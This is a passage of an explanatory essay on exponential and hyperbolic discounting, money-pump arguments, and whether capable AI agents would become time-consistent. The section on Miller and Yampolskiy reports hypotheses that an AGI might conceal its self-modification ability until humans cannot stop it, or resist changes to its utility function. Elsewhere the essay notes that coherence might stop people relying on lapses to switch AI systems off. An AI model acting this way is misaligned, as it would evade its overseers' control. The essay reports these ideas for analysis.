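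Stationarity, the fifth axiom, produces the exponential form. Suppose an agent finds 20 units now as good as 30 tomorrow, and 14 now as good as 20 tomorrow. By stationarity, it finds 30 in two days as good as 20 tomorrow, and therefore as good as 14 now. If we assign 30, 20 and 14 units utilities of 1, k and k², each day of delay multiplies utility by k. Any k between 0 and 1 works if the utility scale is adjusted to match, so the axioms determine the form of the discounting but not its rate.

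Callender (2023) derives stationarity from two normative premises, that preferences should be consistent and that they should be invariant, because stationarity has little appeal of its own. *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* bases both premises on an old philosophical idea, that the time at which something happens does not matter in itself. On this view, preferences should be consistent because it does not matter whether an event is past, present or future, and invariant because the event's place in the calendar does not matter.

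### Exploitability as a mark of irrationality

Callender doubts that being exploitable makes an agent irrational. Few people meet a trader who knows when they will change their minds, and people may reasonably expect never to meet one. Philosophers have long debated a similar argument about beliefs. Someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, known as a Dutch book. But avoiding every possible Dutch book requires certainty about every logical truth, even those a person has no evidence for, which seems more than rationality demands.

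Inconsistency can also guarantee a gain. Suppose the hyperbolic agent starts with a claim to 30 units on Wednesday. On Monday, a trader offers it 3 units and a claim to 16 units on Tuesday in exchange for that claim. On Tuesday, he offers to return the 30-unit claim, plus 2 units, for the 16 units. The agent accepts both trades and ends up with its original claim and 5 extra units, while an exponential discounter with a daily discount factor of 0.9 would refuse the first trade. But the symmetry between guaranteed gains and losses is only formal, because traders have a motive to offer trades that exploit the agent and none to offer these.

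An exploiter also does not need to know any one customer well. Ahmed suggests annual gym memberships as a practical example, since many people buy them and then hardly use them, though he notes that overconfidence may also explain this. A gym with thousands of members needs to know only how often people stay away on average.

The size of the possible loss also matters. Callender compares an exponential discounter whose weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 with an agent whose weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.24. The second agent reverses its preference only when the smaller reward is between 48 and 50 per cent of the larger. With rewards of 49 and 100, a trader could extract at most 1.5 units from it. The exploitation argument therefore counts heavily against large departures from the exponential curve, but only slightly against small ones.

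### Changing selves

Time consistency seems too demanding over long periods, because people's tastes and circumstances change. Callender remarks that someone who bought a bright orange car because they had wanted one ten years earlier would seem strange rather than rational. The philosopher Brian Hedden considered, and later rejected, a principle that requires only that ultimate preferences stay fixed. Under this principle, a person who switches from coffee to chocolate ice cream may still have the same ultimate preference, for whichever flavour they enjoy most at the time. Callender objects that one can redescribe any change of mind in this way, so no experiment could show that someone had violated the principle.

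These cases limit the scope of time consistency but do not refute it. The agent in the running example learns nothing overnight and has the same tastes on Tuesday. Callender accepts that exponential discounting is the right policy for someone setting an alarm clock in the evening, who will be almost the same person eight hours later. He suspects that cases like this are rare, but many everyday failures of self-control take place over a few hours.

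Galperti and Strulovici (2013) raise a different challenge in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*. They prove that an agent whose preferences do not change over time, and who cares about its overall well-being beyond the next period, must be time inconsistent. Suppose an agent's well-being on any day is that day's enjoyment, plus half of the next day's well-being, a quarter of the following day's, and so on. On Monday, a reward of 16 on Tuesday is worth 8. A reward of 30 on Wednesday is worth 15, because it contributes 7.5 directly and another 7.5 by raising Tuesday's well-being. The agent therefore plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the later reward is still worth 15, but the immediate one is now worth 16, so the agent takes the 16.

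This agent makes the same choices as the beta-delta agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, but its inconsistency comes from concern for future well-being, not from a special weakness for immediate rewards. The trader can still money-pump it. Its exploitability shows that its preferences conflict over time, but does not show that it is short-sighted.

### Whether dates may matter

Even if exploitability always showed irrationality, that would not establish exponential discounting. An agent whose discount weights are tied to calendar dates never reverses its preferences, so no trader can money-pump it, even if its discounting is not exponential. Only the premise that calendar dates are arbitrary rules out such an agent.

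Dates can matter for good reasons. Callender once owned a car so unreliable that he never filled its tank, and he notes that his age now puts him in a similar position when he buys a roof or solar panels. A person might sensibly wait ten years for a larger payment at 30 but refuse the same wait at 85, even though this violates invariance.

Preferences can also depend on context. Schwarz's *Time consistency and stationarity* describes someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but does not want one every day. They want wine today because they had none yesterday. They do not want it in ten days, because they will have had some the day before, and they still do not want it when that day comes. Their preferences violate both stationarity and invariance, even though they never disagree with their earlier self.

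Defenders of the premise usually restrict it to "pure" time preferences, which remain after allowing for risk, ageing and everything else that merely accompanies time. Callender replies that nobody can remove all these influences, because ageing is tied to the physical processes that give time its direction. He adds that an agent that did not age or know that life is finite would be too unlike us for its preferences to guide ours. Miller, Norton and Latham agree in *Pure and Impure Time Preferences*, arguing that anything that can deliberate also ages, because deliberation depends on memories and other records of the past, which exist only where the same physical processes operate.

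Two other replies published with Callender's article dispute this. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, argues that a bad reason does not become acceptable when a good one accompanies it. If it is irrational to choose a fish and chip shop because it is likely to cause food poisoning, it is still irrational to choose it partly for that reason and partly because it is cheap. Similarly, nearness in time could be an arbitrary reason even if nobody acted on it alone. Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, adds that difficulty in finding out someone's preferences is no reason to reject a rule about them, since there may still be a fact about whether the person complies.

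In 2023, Callender looked favourably on another reply, which treats a preference for a particular date as part of the reward's utility and lets the discount function depend only on distance from the present. Strotz handled his example of birthday champagne this way. The reply preserves invariance, but an experimenter must then identify every date that matters to a person before concluding that their discounting is irrational.

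Greene's main objection is that the argument from arbitrariness, if it works, also rules out exponential discounting. Philosophers such as Henry Sidgwick and John Rawls held that mere position in time is no reason to care less about something. That is a case against all discounting, just as an anarchist's case against taxation is a case for abolishing taxes rather than for a flat tax. An exponential discounter with a daily factor of 0.9 prefers 28 units on Tuesday to 30 on Wednesday solely because Tuesday is sooner. Greene also asks why, if two people may rationally discount at different rates, one person may not change rates. He concludes that the serious options are to forbid all discounting or to permit any form of it.

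The reply that calendar dates are arbitrary but nearness is not is hard to defend, as a case in Podgorski's *Rationality and Time Bias* (2025) helps to show. His character Garfield minds pain on Mondays more than equal pain on other days, for no further reason. This seems irrational, but on a view that goes back to David Hume, basic preferences need no reasons, and Garfield's do not contradict one another. If Hume is right, Garfield's preference is permissible, and so are weights tied to dates. If basic preferences do need reasons, an exponential discounter must also explain why a reward matters less merely because it is later. Callender's argument is valid, but it therefore fails to single out exponential discounting.

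### Hyperbolic weights from an unknown hazard

In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that a rational agent can have exactly hyperbolic weights because it is uncertain about a risk. Suppose a reward may disappear before it arrives, at a constant rate λ called the hazard. The probability that it survives for a time t is e^(−λt), so an agent that knew λ would discount exponentially. If the agent does not know λ, it must average over the possible values. Sozou gave it an exponential prior with mean k, so that the probability density of each λ is (1/k)·e^(−λ/k). The average chance of survival is then

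∫ e^(−λt) · (1/k) · e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k)/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt),

with the integral running over all λ from zero upwards. The curve flattens because a reward that has survived for a long time probably faces a low hazard. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, derive a more general family of curves from a gamma prior, of which the exponential prior is a special case.

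With k = 1, the agent's weights on Monday are those of the running example, and it values the smaller reward at 8 and the larger at 10. If no failure has occurred by Tuesday, that is evidence that the hazard is low. By Bayes' rule, the agent's estimate of the average hazard falls from 1 to 1/2, and the weight at a further delay of t days becomes 1/(1 + t/2). The agent now values the 30 units at 30 × 2/3 = 20 and the smaller reward at 16, so it waits as planned. Both values have doubled since Monday, and Lattimore and Hutter's condition allows this rescaling.

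The trader's money pump would fail on this agent, because the agent would buy the 30 units on Monday and refuse to sell them back. Schultheis and colleagues note that preferences may change when the hazard estimate varies over time. Given a new offer of 16 units at once or 30 a day later, this agent would take the 16 if the offer came on Monday and wait for the 30 if it came on Tuesday, but its ranking of two rewards with fixed dates never changes.

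Sozou's result therefore justifies the hyperbolic curve, but it does not justify reusing Monday's curve on Tuesday, because that would ignore what the agent learned overnight. The result also does not easily explain the reversals of Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons, which had months of daily sessions to learn how reliable the grain was.

Weights that look hyperbolic can arise from similar mathematics and still lead to reversals. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people may rationally care less about their distant future because fewer memories, beliefs and character traits will connect them to it. Ahmed argues that if these connections fade at different rates, the resulting discounting is not exponential. Suppose half of them have a 50 per cent chance of surviving each day and the other half a 90 per cent chance. A reward is then weighted by 0.7 if it is one day away and by 0.53 if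 it is two days away. On Monday, the person values 16 units on Tuesday at 11.2 and 22 units on Wednesday at 11.7, so they plan to wait for the 22. Surviving until Tuesday does not flatten this curve, because by then the person has formed new short-lived memories and the mixture is the same as before. On Tuesday they value the 22 units at 15.4, so they take the 16 instead.

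## What the result does and does not show about capable AI agents

In debates about AI, hyperbolic discounting serves as an example of a flaw that a capable agent would get rid of. The argument has four steps:

1. A hyperbolic discounter reverses its preferences.
2. Reversals cost it resources.
3. Training, competition or the agent's own changes to its code remove such costs.
4. Capable agents will therefore discount exponentially, or will at least act as if they had one consistent utility function.

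The two conclusions in the last step are very different. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an outcome can include the date of a reward. An agent with weights tied to calendar dates can therefore have one consistent utility function without discounting exponentially. The argument gives some support to the second conclusion and very little to the first.

### Omohundro and Yudkowsky

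The general argument began outside work on discounting. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Otherwise others can exploit it, meaning that it loses resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. His example was someone with circular preferences among Memphis, New York and Chicago, who would keep travelling between them. Competitors and natural selection remove such weaknesses slowly, because they act only on those that someone is already exploiting. A system that can inspect and rewrite its own code could look for all of them in advance, and Omohundro expected it to remove any that did not take too many resources to fix.

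Omohundro does not mention discounting in the lecture or in the paper it is based on, *The Basic AI Drives* (reprinted in Polish translation as Omohundro 2024). He comes closest when he remarks that addicts often describe two personalities, which take control at different times and pursue different goals. He compares such conflicts to a couple who spend their free time arguing about how to use it, and who would both gain from a compromise.

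In the running example, the Monday and Tuesday selves disagree about waiting for the 30 units, but they could also compromise. Suppose that on Monday the agent gives a friend 1.5 units, to be returned on Tuesday only if the agent waits for the 30. On Monday this deposit plan is worth 10 + 0.75 − 1.5 = 9.25, against 8 for the smaller reward the agent would otherwise take. On Tuesday waiting is worth 15 + 1.5 = 16.5, against 16 for taking the smaller reward, so the agent waits. Both selves prefer this outcome to the one without the deposit.

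Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a standard reference for the argument, does not discuss discounting either. Yudkowsky argues that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must be following a "dominated strategy", meaning that some other strategy would have left it better off in one respect and worse off in none.

Yudkowsky's closest parallel to a preference reversal is a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with every probability halved. Yudkowsky imagines that a coin flip determines whether a person plays, and that a switch, initially set to the $1 million, determines which option they play. Someone with these preferences pays a penny before the flip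 to move the switch to the $5 million. If the flip allows them to play, they pay another penny to move it back.

The hyperbolic agent pays twice in the same way, once to swap its Tuesday claim for a Wednesday one and once to swap back. But Yudkowsky's case is about how people weigh probabilities, and he stresses that coherence does not determine what an agent should value. His argument is consistent with an agent valuing a reward on Tuesday more than twice as much as the same reward on Friday, as long as the agent does not later change that valuation.

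Hyperbolic discounting comes up in the debate mainly on online forums. Commenters argue that a hyperbolic discounter that is otherwise rational would modify itself to stop its preferences from reversing. They also argue that an impatient exponential discounter would not make itself more patient, because that would mean giving up early rewards it cares about. Both claims are plausible for an agent that foresees its own choices, but they don't imply that the hyperbolic discounter would become an impatient exponential one.

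### What a self-modifying agent would keep

The choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday comes from *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019). Miller and Yampolskiy argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities or better, can be rational without being time consistent. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options without cycles and chooses the one it ranks highest. The hyperbolic agent meets this definition on both Monday and Tuesday. Its rankings on the two days conflict, but two people with different tastes also have conflicting rankings, and both can be rational.

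Such an agent may still want to change. On Monday it would like its later self to wait, and if it can rewrite its own preferences, it can make sure of this. Miller and Yampolskiy's solution is to replace the weight 1/(1 + t) with

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of periods since the rewrite. If the agent rewrites itself on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1. The 16 units, now available at once, have a weight of 1/2 and are worth 8. The 30 units, a day away, have a weight of 1/3 and are worth 10. These are Monday's values, so the agent waits.

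The rewritten agent is still not an exponential discounter. Its weights from Monday onwards are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the ratio between successive weights changes. It is also no longer time-invariant. If it is offered 16 units at once or 30 a day later, it takes the 16 on Monday but waits on Tuesday. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem permits this, because the weights the agent gives to future dates on any later day are a rescaled copy of those it gave to the same dates on Monday.

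The difference between the rewritten agent and an exponential discounter grows with time. On the day of the rewrite, the agent cares half as much about tomorrow as about today. A month later it cares about 97 per cent as much, and after a year 99.7 per cent. An exponential discounter that started out equally impatient would stay at 50 per cent forever. Someone who used the coherence argument to predict exponential discounting would therefore expect the agent to stay short-sighted, when it will actually come to plan years ahead.

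The result also depends on when the agent rewrites itself. If a copy of the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday instead of Monday, it locks in Tuesday's weights and takes the 16 units, while the original waits for the 30. Both agents are consistent after their rewrites, even though they choose differently.

Omohundro expected AI systems to protect their utility functions from change. He compared an altered system to a book lover whom an arsonist has reprogrammed to burn books. But a hyperbolic discounter that keeps the formula 1/(1 + t) can reverse on Tuesday a plan it made on Monday, so it must change the formula to protect its present ranking of dated rewards. Omohundro allowed that an agent might alter its utility function to influence other agents, for example by adding a taste for revenge that deters attackers. Miller and Yampolskiy extend this exception to changes that influence the agent's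 own later selves.

A hyperbolic agent would act like an exponential one, without changing at all, if it could borrow and lend freely at a fixed interest rate. Miller and Yampolskiy note that anyone who can do this will discount money at that rate. Suppose the rate is 10 per cent a day. An agent that is due 30 on Wednesday can borrow 27.3 against it on Tuesday, which beats taking 16 on Tuesday however impatient the agent is. It therefore chooses the 30 on both Monday and Tuesday. Its preferences are still inconsistent, however, because it may plan on Monday to save the money and then spend it on Tuesday.

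### Why an agent might not rewrite itself

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might keep its inconsistent preferences, at least for a while:

- Its creators may have blocked changes to its utility function, perhaps because they thought they had got it right.
- It may dislike being changed, or find that the change would sacrifice another of its goals.
- It may control its later self by other means, such as leaving it with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information, so that following the old plan is its safest course.
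- It may hide its ability to rewrite itself until humans can no longer stop it.
- It may be too busy. The universe is expanding, so an agent racing to capture distant resources loses some of them for good with every nanosecond's delay.
- It may have no reliable measure of elapsed time, since clocks run at different rates near a black hole or at very high speeds.

The first three could last, but the fourth and fifth only postpone the rewrite, and an agent could probably deal with the sixth by tying its weights to one designated clock. The rewrite might also take more resources than it is worth. In the running example, it is worth no more to the agent than a binding contract, at most 2 units on Monday, although an agent that faces many such choices would gain more. A naive agent would give up nothing for the rewrite, because it expects to wait anyway.

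Miller and Yampolskiy also think that an AGI whose goals emerged unpredictably from its code would "almost certainly" be time inconsistent, because most discount functions are. This is much less convincing, because training does not pick a discount function at random, even if most conceivable functions are inconsistent. A system that aims to bring about some result may also not discount at all, and zero discounting is consistent.

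### Agents without a utility function

The weaker conclusion, that capable agents will act as if they had one utility function, faces a different objection. Its defenders often cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, by which an agent can be described as maximising expected utility exactly when its preferences obey four axioms. The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that this theorem is not about losses. He argues that none of the theorems usually cited proves that an agent without a utility function will make dominated choices. Money pump arguments are meant to prove this, but they need further assumptions, which may be false of AI systems.

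Thornley focuses on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. That isn't indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the egg once the dollar was added. Someone with these preferences could lose the dollar in a money pump, by swapping the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. They can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. This rule never makes them act against their preferences, because they have no preference between the album and the egg alone.

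One reply from defenders is that the person has no reason to follow the rule at the second swap, because the dollar is no longer on offer and the bare egg is no worse than the album. Thornley answers that an AI system might follow the rule whether or not rationality requires it. Another reply is that the rule makes the agent behave more and more like one with complete preferences as it turns options down. Thornley accepts this but says the process could take a very long time or never finish. Some defenders also say they never expected perfect coherence, only that AI systems will be coherent enough that people cannot rely on lapses to, for example, switch them off. No theorem about perfect agents could establish or refute this more modest claim.

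Adam Bales also argues, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, that even if advanced AI systems avoid exploitation, it does not follow that they will act as if they maximised expected utility.

Thornley's rule helps a hyperbolic discounter less, since such an agent has complete preferences at every moment. In the money pump, the agent gives up its 16 units on Monday for a claim to 30, paying half a unit. The rule then forbids it to swap back on Tuesday, because 16 units less two fees is worse than the 16 it gave up. But on Tuesday the agent values the swap at 15.5 and its claim at 15, so here the rule makes it act against its preferences. The agent would need another motive to follow the rule, such as a commitment to its earlier plans.

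In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson counts a pump as successful only if the agent pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. The simple swap fails this test because a sophisticated agent refuses the first trade. Ahmed's example of Alice, who trades away well-being on both days despite foreseeing both offers, comes much closer to passing. The second step of the argument therefore holds for naive agents generally, but for sophisticated ones only in particular situations.

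### Whether the agent has a reason to change

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, asks why an incoherent agent would want to become coherent. Each of the agent's trades was an improvement by its own preferences, even if together they lost it money for nothing. That loss is bad by the standard of a consistent utility function, which the agent does not have.

Yudkowsky has a partial answer. The penny in his examples can stand for anything the agent could have used, including time, so an agent that trades in circles has less left for its other goals. This answer works if the agent's other preferences are stable enough for that to count as a loss.

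For a hyperbolic discounter, Grace's question has a more definite answer. The agent has a reason to change on Monday, when it prefers an outcome that its later self will reject, but not on Tuesday, when it prefers the 16 units and can have them. The motive for reform therefore arises on Monday, and it is a motive to preserve the weights the agent has that day, not to adopt exponential ones.

Outside pressure can work even if the agent has no reason to change. A company can replace a system that loses money, and training can alter a system whatever it prefers. But such pressure acts only on losses that occur, as Omohundro said of evolution. If training never includes a choice between rewards at different times, it does not penalise preference reversals. Engineers can also introduce inconsistency. Many control systems plan a fixed number of steps ahead and then plan again after each step. This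 method remains common because it works well in most tasks, but a moving horizon of this kind led Lattimore and Hutter's two-step agent to put off its reward for ever.

### The exponential factor in reinforcement learning

Many AI agents discount exponentially because their designers chose it, not because the agents were under any pressure to do so. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and its designers usually add up the rewards with Samuelson's formula, choosing k themselves. If k is 0.99 and no reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed 100, however long the task lasts. The formula also lets the system learn one step at a time, because the value of a situation is the immediate reward plus k times the value of the next situation.

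This shortcut does not work with hyperbolic weights, because no single factor converts Tuesday's values into Monday's. In the running example, the 16 units are worth 16 on Tuesday and 8 on Monday, half as much. The 30 units are worth 15 on Tuesday and 10 on Monday, two thirds as much. Like Samuelson, designers choose the exponential form largely because it is convenient. They also apply the discount to steps in a task, which may last milliseconds, so we can infer little from it about how the trained system would compare a reward this year with one next year.

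Designers can build agents that use hyperbolic weights. Averaging the exponential weight kᵗ over all discount factors k from 0 to 1 gives exactly the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + t). In 2019 William Fedus and colleagues used this to build a learning agent that estimates values under many exponential discount factors at once and combines them to approximate the value under hyperbolic discounting.

The form of discounting also matters for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns what people want by watching them. In a 2024 paper on partial identifiability that also restates Strotz's theorem, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate prove that the behaviour of a person who does not discount exponentially generally gives too little information about their goals to determine which course of action would be best for them.

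In a variant of the running example, suppose an observer knows that a person uses the weights 1/(1 + t), and sees them take 16 units on Tuesday instead of a later reward whose value to them is unknown. The choice shows only that the later reward is worth less than 32 units. If it is worth between 24 and 32, the person wanted on Monday to wait, and might have welcomed help in doing so. If it is worth less than 24, they never wanted to wait. If the person instead discounted exponentially at a known rate, Tuesday's choice would also reveal Monday's preference.

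### Discounting in language models

Nobody sets a rate at which a language model should discount money over months or years, so any discounting pattern it shows must come from its training. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between one sum of money now and another later. A hyperbola closely fitted the answers of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. This counts against the idea that training automatically produces exponential discounting, although GPT-4o is far less capable than the best models of late 2026.

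The experiment did not show a preference reversal. Its questions compared an immediate payment with a delayed one from a single point in time, so no model made a plan and later had the chance to abandon it. Predicting a reversal from such answers requires assuming time invariance, which is fairly safe for a language model. A model with fixed parameters and no record of earlier conversations should answer a question about "today or tomorrow" the same way on Monday and Tuesday.

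But even with invariance, the fitted curve is not enough to show that the model reverses its preferences. Enke and colleagues' work on people suggests that someone who does not fully account for long waits can produce a hyperbolic curve without ever reversing. To rule this out, an experimenter must also ask the model to choose between two future payments, and then ask about the same pair when the earlier one is due.

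Hypothetical questions about money may also be a poor guide to how a model acts, since it was trained on many human answers to similar questions and will not receive the payment. A better test would give an AI agent a task lasting several days, let it record a plan to pass up a smaller reward for a larger, later one, and then offer it the smaller reward when that became available. If the agent can read its own notes, it may keep to the plan simply because it wrote the plan down, whatever the shape of its discount curve.
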